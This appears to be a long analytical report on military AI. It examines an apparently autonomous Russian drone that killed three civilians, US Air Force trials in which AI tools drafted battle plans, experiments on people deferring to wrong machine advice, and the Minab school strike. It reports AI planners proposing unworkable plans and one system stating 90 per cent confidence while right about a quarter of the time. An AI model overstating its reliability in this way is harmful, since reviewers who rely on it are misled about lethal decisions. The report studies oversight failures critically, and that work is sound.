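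Losing the link also means that nobody can call off the attack. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover 1,000 metres. If a civilian walks into view during that time, an attack that was lawful when the pilot locked on may no longer be lawful, and a pilot with a working link may be able to turn the drone away.

Drones that choose their own targets have so far appeared mainly in tests. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) relies on a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, who described a test two years earlier with drones set to destroy anything in a given area. In such a test, people choose the area and the software chooses everything else, so the targets are valid only if the area contains nobody who should not be attacked, such as a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender. Meduza reports that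 Ukraine is also testing systems that select targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, and that no deaths from those attacks have come to light.

### The Zaporizhzhia drone

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flying towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded, Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Bondar calls this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

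Ukrainian officers and experts who examined the wreckage believe that Russian operators sent the drone, a cheap fixed-wing model called Molniya, towards the station and left the final choice of target to software. They have several reasons:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- This one flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.
- Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones, of a kind that engineers use for robotics and computer vision.
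- The computers were unencrypted, so experts could read the stored images of terrain and the code listing the kinds of object the software had learned to attack, which reportedly included propane tanks.

The first three findings are weak evidence of autonomous target selection. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) points out that a drone without an antenna could be flying to programmed coordinates. Such a drone could still have a use for the Nvidia computer, although DroneXL argues otherwise. An earlier Russian drone used the same type of computer to find its way by comparing camera images with stored terrain when satellite navigation failed. The code is much stronger evidence, because a drone that only had to find its way would not need to recognise propane tanks.

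Even the code shows only what the software could do, not what it did on that flight. The drone hit a wall before it reached the station, so it may not have selected a tank. The public evidence also comes largely from one side in the war. Kramer's newspaper photographed Nvidia computers in two other drones, but Meduza notes that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. According to *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, published by Tom's Hardware, investigators read data from computers recovered from this attack and from intact test drones, and the published accounts do not separate what they learned from each.

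If the investigators are right, people chose the station and the kind of object to attack, and the software only had to pick a particular tank. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the drone as a preprogrammed tool trained in simulation to find specific objects. It would still count as an autonomous weapon system, because nobody had to approve the final target.

Poor navigation was apparently the immediate cause of the deaths. The drone failed to get around an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. The case is therefore not evidence that the software misidentified anything. It also can't be used to calculate a success rate, because we don't know how many of these drones Russia has launched or how many reached a target.

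Local officials said that the tests in Zaporizhzhia had concentrated on petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, and that they did not know why Russia had chosen these targets. It may have chosen the pumps and propane tanks because they stand still in the open, which makes them easier to recognise than a camouflaged vehicle. The city's acting mayor counted 54 Russian drone strikes on petrol stations in the 24 days to 27 July, which include this attack, but it is unclear how many involved autonomous drones.

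Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, thinks the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes in order to fix them. A version that could fly around buildings would have a higher hit rate. On 6 July, that version might have reached the station and hit a propane tank. This would count as a success in a test of the software, whether or not the station was a lawful target and however many people were standing nearby.

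## The US Air Force's tests of AI against human planners

In January 2026 the US Air Force reported that AI had beaten people at both speed and accuracy in a single experiment, whereas makers of AI-guided drones mainly claim better aim and Maven's users mainly claim higher output. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article by Henley, reports that software produced battle plans up to 90 per cent faster than military staff. Judges considered 97 per cent of the best tool's plans viable, compared with 48 per cent of the staff's.

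Published figures of this kind are rare. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) say in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that military secrecy makes it difficult to assess how mature AI planning systems are. The Air Force, however, ran most of these experiments in an unclassified office in Las Vegas and let a reporter watch part of one.

### How the experiments worked

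The Air Force calls its series of tests the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The tests concern air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* describes the model behind the tests, which divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. Each decision feeds into the next. For example, someone decides whether an object should become a target, then picks a weapon for it, then plans the full attack, including refuelling, intelligence and other support.

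Each DASH in 2025 covered one of these decisions. Battle managers first worked through a simulated operation with their usual tools, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*. Software teams watched, wrote programs for the same task over two weeks, and then tried out the programs with the battle managers in further simulations. In May 2026, an experiment called MASH combined the three tasks from 2025.

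| Experiment | Task | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions against an object are possible, permitted and desirable | Average decision time cut to a seventh | Errors on par with people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose a weapon for an identified target | Under 10 seconds, against about 16 minutes for people | Errors on par with people |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build a full plan | Up to 90% faster than people, who took about 19 minutes | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |
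| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Five or six taskings in the time of one, by one officer's account | No figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | Ambiguous problems with no perfect answer | No figure | No figure |

### Fast plans with subtle errors

*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the Department of War's official account of DASH 2, reports that software generated 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

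How much faster the software was depends on how speed is measured. Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the experiments, said it was 16 times faster in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer who works with the same team, said that people made three plans in about 16 minutes and software made ten in about eight seconds, which is 120 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compared the number of plans made per minute and got 400 times. That figure counts every extra plan as extra speed, so it is a poor guide for a commander who needs one good plan.

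Claude also said that some of the software's plans would not have worked. He gave the example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, of choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. It takes expertise to notice that an otherwise plausible weapon's sensor will not work through cloud, whereas a planner would immediately spot a proposal to send tanks on an air mission.

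Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosted the experiments, said errors of this kind occurred because the Air Force had not given the software any weather data, whereas a person would have considered the weather without being told to. The software's output may therefore have been reasonable given the information it had. This is only partly reassuring, since staff in a real operation will also forget to supply information that seems too obvious to mention.

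Claude's account is consistent with the claim that the software was as accurate as people, because both may have made many errors. Ohlund said one company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time, and that a single fix would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. If a tool with 70 per cent validity produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, it would give an average of 210 valid options and 90 invalid ones per problem, which is more than anyone could check.

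The tools ranked their options, so a battle manager could look at only the first few. The most useful measure would then be how often the top-ranked option was valid, but the published results don't include it. A long list also gives less protection than it seems to, because many options can fail for the same reason. For example, if the software has no weather data, clouds will make all its infrared options fail.

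But a longer list can include options that a crew would have missed. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance plane, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a plane.

### 97 per cent against 48 per cent

DASH 3 had harder problems, from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift. The tools produced plans in under a minute. The measure of success was the share of plans that were "viable and tactically valid". Like predictive value, this measure does not account for good plans that nobody proposed.

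The headline comparison is between the best tool and typical people. Six companies supplied tools, but the Air Force published only the best score, and it gave no score for the best human crew. Some of a winner's lead can be luck. If six equally good tools each produced viable plans 85 per cent of the time, and judges assessed 20 plans from each, there would be about a 69 per cent chance that at least one tool would score 95 per cent or more. Luck has less effect as the number of plans grows, and it could not explain a gap of 49 percentage points. Still, a buyer of one of the other five tools should not expect 97 per cent of its plans to be viable.

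Ohlund acknowledged other limits of the comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. He said the organisers had deliberately given the crews unfamiliar problems. Most of the crews had trained for Air Force operations in the air, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare, and the crews had an hour to solve them. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

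The organisers did this because the Air Force wants a network that connects all the services, so its battle managers will have to use weapons they do not know well. They also put the crews under time pressure because crews would face it in a war.

The data were also unfamiliar, because the organisers used unclassified approximations of weapons' performance so that companies could take part. Battle managers normally use real figures on classified networks, where new software can take months to approve. Both the crews and the software received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including the commander's aims and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Many of the people forgot or misremembered details under pressure, whereas the computer, Ohlund said, "does not forget".

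The best tool's developers, however, had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for the software. The time of under a minute presumably excludes this work, just as the crews' 19 minutes exclude the reading they did beforehand. In a real campaign, weapon stocks and enemy positions keep changing, so someone would have to keep preparing the data, or pay for software that could.

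Weather was again a gap because the simulation could not fully include it, and staff had to announce effects such as a closed airfield themselves. The error Claude described in DASH 2, choosing an infrared weapon for a cloudy day, may have had little chance to appear in DASH 3. The 97 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed it.

Henley and Breaking Defense attribute the evaluation to the Air Force but do not identify the people who judged the plans. It is also unclear what standard a plan had to meet, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Judges who knew could have been biased for or against those plans. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that were a good starting point. She may have used one of the weaker tools, or a plan may have counted as viable even though it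 needed more work.

The human score of 48 per cent is also suspiciously low. If trained battle managers made workable plans less than half the time in their normal jobs, the Air Force would have noticed. In DASH 2, people made errors about as often as the software did. Unfamiliar problems, stand-in data and time pressure most likely all lowered the human score.

But armies do face unfamiliar problems under pressure, and the developers had only two weeks. DASH 3 is good evidence that a well-prepared tool can produce more workable first plans than stressed crews working outside their specialism. It provides little evidence about how specialists would perform with their own systems and data, and a viable plan can still be aimed at an invalid target.

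Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use or could replace human planners. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, then the squadron's director of operations, told DefenseScoop that DASH was "true experimentation", not a test that people expect to pass. Its main purpose is to help the Air Force decide what software to buy. That explains why developers sat beside the crews and changed their programs during the experiment. Such changes can improve the software, but they make its performance hard to measure reliably.

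The order of the trials may also have exaggerated the gains. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how battle managers in DASH 1 worked first without the software and then faced similar scenarios with it, so some of the improvement could come from practice. Practice alone is unlikely to make a crew seven times faster in two weeks, but a fair comparison would have half the crews start with the software.

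### Later results

In MASH, a battle manager used three programs in sequence, each from a different team. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia said his crew had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, but could finish five or six in that time with the software. That is about 8 to 12 minutes per tasking.

The gain of five or six times is one officer's impression after a week of practice, and Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysis of the data was still going on. But it is much more believable for real work than a gain of 120 or 400 times, because it covers a whole tasking with people still involved.

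The most recent DASH, in July 2026, focused less on speed. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no times or accuracy scores. The crews faced trade-offs with no perfect answer and rules on the use of force that changed during the scenario. Ohlund said the future of battle management "isn't just about accelerating our reaction time". Accuracy will be harder to score on problems like these because experts may disagree about which plans are good.

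### One fast step in a long process

Planning is one of the 13 steps in battle management. The others include reading orders and coordinating with other units, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management*. Speeding up one step shortens the whole process only by the time that step used to take:

share of total time saved = (old step time − new step time) / old total time

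If the whole process takes three hours, software that cuts planning from 19 minutes to one saves 18 minutes, or 10 per cent of the total. The table gives some variations. Apart from the 19 minutes and Sochia's estimate, the times are assumptions.

| Change | New total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Planning takes 1 minute instead of 19 | 162 minutes | 10% |
| Planning takes no time at all | 161 minutes | 10.6% |
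| Planning takes 1 minute and produces ten plans, which staff check for 2 minutes each | 182 minutes | None (2 minutes lost) |
| Three steps that took an hour now take 10 minutes, as in Sochia's estimate | 130 minutes | 28% |

Once planning takes only a minute, making it even faster saves almost no time, and careful checking can use up all the time saved. Joining several steps, as MASH did, helps much more. The saving may be smaller than the formula gives if other work is going on at the same time. For example, having a plan ready 18 minutes early saves no time if the aircraft are still refuelling.

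Army planning shows the same pattern. The Modern War Institute at West Point described a staff that used AI to turn a spoken briefing into the first draft of a brigade's orders in 30 minutes. By then the officers were twelve hours into their planning, and they had needed that time to work out what to say in the briefing.

Errors compound across steps, unlike time savings. If each of 13 steps is right 97 per cent of the time, and nobody corrects a mistake, the whole sequence is right about 67 per cent of the time (0.97¹³). People or later steps would correct some mistakes, so the real figure should be higher. But a mistake about whether something is a target comes early in the sequence, and even excellent planning afterwards will not fix it.

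### Whether the faster side wins

The Air Force wants faster planning because it believes the side that decides faster will win. Breaking Defense explains that commanders gather intelligence, decide and send orders in a repeating cycle, and that a force that completes the cycle faster can "lap" its enemy, leaving it to respond to a situation that has already changed.

The most quoted slogan for this view, "speed wins", comes from a memo of 9 January 2026 on the Department of War's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). It refers to how fast the department adopts AI and learns from it, not how fast commanders decide in battle. However, the department also orders officials in the memo to report monthly on "operational cycle-time", and some of the projects covered use AI to manage battles. The department calls for measures of "mission impact" but gives no similar order to report errors.

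The argument for speed rests on several premises, including that acting earlier brings an advantage. This is plainly true when a missile is on its way or a mobile launcher is about to drive off. The premise is much weaker for targets that don't move, such as a headquarters or a bridge.

The benefit of faster decisions also depends on whether decision-making is what delays a force. If an aircraft needs 40 minutes to reach the target, a plan that arrives 18 minutes sooner helps only if the aircraft can leave sooner. Staff work does cause long delays in large operations, so this assumption is often reasonable, but it needs checking for each kind of operation.

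Quick decisions must also be about as good as slow ones. Otherwise, a force might just act sooner on wrong information. Suppose software flags 100 vehicles as missile launchers, but only 70 are launchers and the other 30 are civilian trucks. Vehicles of both kinds gradually drive away.

| | Attack after 3 minutes | Attack after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers still in reach | 63 | 49 |
| Trucks still in reach | 27 | 21 |
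| Trucks that staff recognise in time | 0 | 18 |
| Launchers attacked | 63 | 49 |
| Civilian trucks attacked | 27 | 3 |

Attacking sooner destroys 14 more launchers but hits 24 more civilian trucks. A commander might have strong reasons to hurry if those launchers are about to fire at a city, and waiting would achieve nothing if the staff would learn nothing new in the extra seven minutes. The value of speed therefore depends on how quickly the targets disappear and how quickly the information improves. In the Tornado case of 2003, the British board thought the wrong label would probably have corrected itself if the Patriot crew had waited.

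RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* attributes the strike on the Minab school to old, faulty data. A few more minutes would not have helped unless someone had used them to look for a mistake. The paper also raises a wider concern that armed forces are giving up deliberation for speed. Software gets faster every year but people do not think any faster, so its pace may start to drive their decisions.

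If both sides buy similar software, neither keeps an advantage, but both have less time to think, which raises the risk of accidental escalation. In 2003 an American pilot fired on a friendly Patriot battery because its radar had locked on to him. A similar mistake between hostile countries in a crisis could bring a counterattack within minutes, before either government knew what had happened. Each side might also feel that it must strike first because the other could act so quickly. This argument is strongest before a war or early in one, because countries already fighting at full strength have less room to escalate, unless they have nuclear weapons.

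Finally, winning more of these exchanges has to lead to winning the war, and a high tempo like that of the strikes on Iran does not prove that it will.

### Spending the time saved on judgement

Defenders of AI planning reply that people can plan faster without thinking less. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the Air Force's model of 52 decisions, told DefenseScoop that he wants AI to do most of the computation so that people have more time for moral decisions and creative solutions. RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* suggests that when time is short, operators can act at once on a quick, imperfect plan from the software, then use the time gained to make a better one with their usual methods.

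In a large exercise in April 2026, an American brigade used AI to analyse the mission and write orders. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said his staff did not use it to devise plans because large language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space", according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). The staff could send out a first warning order in under half an hour. Battalions finished their orders 72 hours ahead and used the time to rehearse and build extra obstacles. Their defence held against three simulated chemical attacks and an attempt by robots to break through.

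Bell's view of language models is compatible with DASH 3, because developers had built the DASH 3 tools for planning and the tools could work out routes. His account comes from one commander, and no similar brigade did the exercise without AI. But it is a concrete example of staff using saved time to think and prepare.

The reply is in tension with the argument it defends, because staff can use a saved minute to act earlier or to think longer, but not both. Bell's brigade was defending, so the enemy's attack set the deadline, and the staff could use any time they saved before then. A crew trying to hit a launcher before it moves has no such spare time. In MASH, Sochia's crew used the time they saved to complete more taskings.

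More time for judgement also helps only if people can recognise a bad plan. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's battle-management programmes, argued for limiting AI to narrow uses at first, so that operators still have a good sense of what the results should look like. The experiments have since moved towards longer chains of software and weapons from every service. Mucheberger said after DASH 2 that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. AI could help people without that training the most, although they are also the least able to check its plans.

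## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's errors

A person who makes the final decision guards against a machine's errors only if they can tell good advice from bad. Someone who approves every recommendation adds delay and catches no errors. Someone who rejects a tenth of the recommendations at random stops a tenth of the errors, but also a tenth of the good advice.

People can misjudge a machine's output in two opposite ways. Automation bias, or trusting the machine too much, can lead someone to act on a false alarm or to miss a danger because no alarm sounded. The Patriot crews of 2003 are a standard example. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right. The crew of the Vincennes, who overlooked correct altitude data, are an example of this.

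More human control is not always safer. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. She argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security unless training and design help that person judge the machine.

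### Identifying aircraft with advice that is wrong half the time

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this question in a military setting. The survey covered 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had a guide to the wing taper, wing tips and tail to look for. They first did five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback, then ten test rounds with a time limit of either 10 or 7 seconds. In the first five of these test rounds, the aircraft's features were partly hidden. In the last five, which were harder, one feature was completely hidden.

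After most answers, participants received advice from a supposed team member and could change their minds. The researchers varied three things at random:

- The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
- The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still going through it.
- The advice was either right or wrong.

Participants received no advice in about one round in nine. Unknown to them, the advice they did receive was wrong as often as it was right, so always following it would have been no better than tossing a coin.

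Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Random advice agrees with a person's first answer about half the time, leaving no reason to change it. If nobody switched after the adviser agreed with them, participants changed their answer in about 46 per cent of the rounds in which the adviser disagreed.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers on an AI's advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But a switch can correct a mistake as well as cause one, so these rates measure reliance on AI, not automation bias. A more relevant result is that, among people who had done badly when practising, the share of switches that corrected a mistake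 rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

The description of the adviser made little difference. Participants were less than two percentage points more likely to switch when the AI was described as extensively tested than when it was described as still in testing.

### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against the guide.

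| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched after advice, according to the summary tables | 23% | 14% |
| Switched after advice, according to the text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

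The paper does not explain why it gives two sets of switching rates, but in both the cadets switched much less than the public. They also followed wrong advice less than half as often.

The figures of 9.0 and 3.9 per cent understate how often each group gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. They appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake. The last row of the table leaves those rounds out, but it still includes people whose first answer was already wrong and matched the advice. If first answers were right as often as during practice, the public gave up a right answer about 35 per cent of the time when the AI contradicted it (18.2 / 52), and the cadets about 11 per cent (8.3 / 77).

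The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to believe. The AI should have been right in about 796 of the public's 1,592 rounds, so 718 rejections would mean that people turned down right advice 90 per cent of the time. The count probably includes everyone who had already given the right answer and kept it. If so, the 45 per cent figure does not measure algorithm aversion and cannot support the paper's conclusion that aversion was more common than automation bias. The paper acknowledges that its measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

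The researchers suggest that military education, including teaching about AI, may explain why the cadets did better, but say they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives some reason for doubt. The cadets knew far more about AI than the public, yet neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores predicted who followed wrong advice once the analysis accounted for who was a cadet. Other parts of their training might matter, or West Point may admit people who are already more careful. The cadets were all American and mostly men, and only 45 per cent of those invited completed the survey.

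The three-year gap between the samples is another possible explanation. The public answered in 2022, before most people had much experience of chatbots. The paper argues that the task was equally hard in both years because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That is true, but people who have since seen chatbots invent facts may have become warier of AI advice. A new sample of civilian students would help settle this.

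Much of what was classed as automation bias in the experiment may have been a sensible response to a misleading description of the software. The public's score of 52 per cent on a question with two possible answers is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from software described as extensively tested. On this reading, the public's main problem was that they could not do the task themselves and so could not check the software's advice.

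Wrong answers harmed nobody, and the cadets earned 0.1 per cent of their course marks for completing the survey. Real stakes might make people more careful, but stress and fatigue might make them less so. The cadets were not yet officers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that groups differ in how readily they accept wrong advice, but weak evidence of how often a targeting officer would accept it.

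### Random advice on whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tried to make the stakes feel more serious. Before the task, they showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike.

Participants then saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but not that its advice was random. It disagreed with them in half of the 12 rounds.

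| | Laboratory, 135 students | Online, 423 adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants also became about 16 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, when the robot agreed with them, even though its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

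In the online experiment, people changed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a humanoid robot that talked and gestured, and in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box. The robot's human appearance was therefore not the main cause. People who thought the robot was intelligent were more likely to change their answers.

Participants had little chance of discovering that the advice was random, because they never learned which answers were right. A student who was right 72 per cent of the time would expect even a perfect adviser to disagree in three or four rounds out of 12, so six disagreements might raise suspicion but would not prove that the advice was random. Participants also could not check the advice against the photographs, because the symbol was no longer visible. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble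 real military target identification. But it does show that most people will defer to a machine of unknown quality when they are unsure, even after a reminder that a mistake could kill children.

People may be more sceptical when the question is moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, several participants doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none described following its advice blindly. But the participants were describing their own reasoning, and people may not notice how much advice has influenced them.

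### Why better machines can get less scrutiny

Both experiments used advice that was wrong half the time, a far higher error rate than that of any system an army would knowingly buy. A more reliable system makes fewer errors, but people are less likely to catch the ones it makes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to notice errors when a system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift.

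Checking a reliable system less carefully is partly reasonable. If a system is wrong once in a thousand cases, a reviewer can check hundreds of recommendations without finding an error, and checking starts to seem pointless. The danger is that conditions change and the system begins to fail more often while the reviewer trusts it as much as before.

Trust in a machine can build up quickly. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Unlike the public in the aircraft experiment, the radiologists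 were professionals who could do the task well without help and had the image in front of them.

### How much a reviewer helps

The value of a reviewer depends on the catch rate, the share of the system's errors that the reviewer stops:

error rate after review = system's error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If a system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and a reviewer catches half of its errors, 2.5 per cent of its recommendations are still wrong after review. The very experienced radiologists caught slightly less than half. The catch rates in the table are assumptions.

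| | Errors per 1,000 recommendations | Catch rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 50 | 0% | 50 (5%) |
| Reviewer with enough time | 50 | 50% | 25 (2.5%) |
| Hurried reviewer | 50 | 20% | 40 (4%) |
| Better system, more trusting reviewer | 30 | 10% | 27 (2.7%) |

In the last row, the supplier has cut the system's errors by 40 per cent, but the final result is slightly worse than with the old system and a careful reviewer. Speed matters too, because if the reviewer has to hurry when the system makes 5,000 recommendations instead of 1,000, 200 errors get through instead of 25.

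A second reviewer who also catches half of the errors would reduce the number missed from 25 to 12 or 13, but only if the errors the first reviewer missed are no harder for the second to catch than the rest. If both trust the same misleading screen, the second may catch none of the errors the first missed.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) provides some evidence on how people use a machine's answer when hurried. Its 129 participants saw two photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether they showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a facial recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and answered again.

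When the system was wrong, seeing its answer reduced people's share of right answers by 31 per cent in the 10-second rounds, 45 per cent in the 5-second rounds and 44 per cent in the 2-second rounds. A reviewer who would have spotted half of the errors alone would spot about 34 per cent after seeing the system's answer with 10 seconds per pair, and 28 per cent with 2 seconds. If the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the error rate after review would be 3.3 per cent with 10 seconds and 3.6 per cent with 2 seconds. The difference between the time limits could be due to chance, since the system made only two errors at each. But people with less time were also less accurate before they saw the system's answer, so time pressure makes reviewers less accurate even if it doesn't increase automation bias.

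Overall, the system raised people's accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent, a large benefit, but it would have scored 92.3 per cent alone. People accepted many of its errors and overruled it when it was right. The photographs disappeared before participants saw the system's answer, so they could not look again, though a real reviewer often can.

The formula leaves out this second kind of mistake. If the reviewer with enough time also rejects 3 per cent of the 950 correct recommendations, that adds about 28 mistakes to the 25 remaining errors. The total of 53 is higher than the 50 errors the system would have made alone. In targeting, wrongly rejecting a strike lets a real target go, which can also lead to deaths, but wrongly approving one may kill civilians. A reviewer can therefore make the process less accurate overall and still protect people.

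### What training and interfaces can change

Showing people a system's errors is one of the more promising kinds of training. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites earlier research in which people who had seen a system's errors during training later checked it more and showed less automation bias. An army could plant known errors in exercises, which would also let it measure what share each reviewer catches. Public accounts of systems such as Maven and Lavender do not include such catch rates.

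Telling users how reliable a system is can help if they pay attention and the information is true. The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing, whereas the matched public barely distinguished between the two. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin see this as a sign of well-judged trust. But the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so paying attention to it could not make the cadets more accurate. The Air Force program's stated confidence was 90 per cent, but it was right about 25 per cent of the time, so a reviewer who relied on the stated figure would have been badly misled.

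*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and found that explaining a system's reasoning often makes the system more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people who know little about AI. The paper recommends designs that make users verify the system's advice for themselves.

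Encouraging people to check a machine's output is sensible, but evidence that it works is limited. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on software that warns of dangerous prescriptions, concluded that previously tested remedies for over-reliance on automation, including those that encouraged checking, had little success. It also found that correct warnings greatly reduced prescribing errors, so removing the software would have done harm too.

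A review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, whose abstract is reprinted in Ethical Psychology (2026), lists measures that can reduce automation bias: holding users accountable, moving the advice to a different place on the screen, updating the stated confidence, and giving information instead of a recommendation. For example, a targeting screen could show that a vehicle has stopped beside a known launch site without labelling the vehicle a target.

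More warnings are not necessarily better. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when ice disrupted the speed readings and the autopilot switched off. The cockpit systems then produced so many alerts that the pilots had great difficulty recognising the stall.

Another proposal is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which measures of this kind reduced excessive trust in AI advice on planning healthy meals. But participants in their own experiment, like those in the aircraft and face-matching experiments, had to answer before they saw any advice, and many still deferred to it. Recording the person's judgement and combining it with the machine's, without asking the person to reconsider, may work better. Hua and colleagues report that in earlier face-matching studies, statistically combining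 independent human and machine decisions outperformed either alone. In targeting, a simple version would be to hold a strike whenever the person and the machine disagree, until someone finds new evidence.

All of these measures require the reviewer to have something to check the advice against. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants had a picture and a guide. The officer in Gaza who spent about 20 seconds confirming that each target was a man had no similar way to check whether that man was a militant. More time would have helped him only if he had used it to look at independent evidence.

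## The strike on the school in Minab

The best-known claim about the Maven Smart System's speed is that it lets about 20 soldiers do work that took more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American forces used Maven in a campaign that struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. They hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The US target database still listed the school as a naval facility.

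### Twenty people, 2,000 people and 1,000 targets

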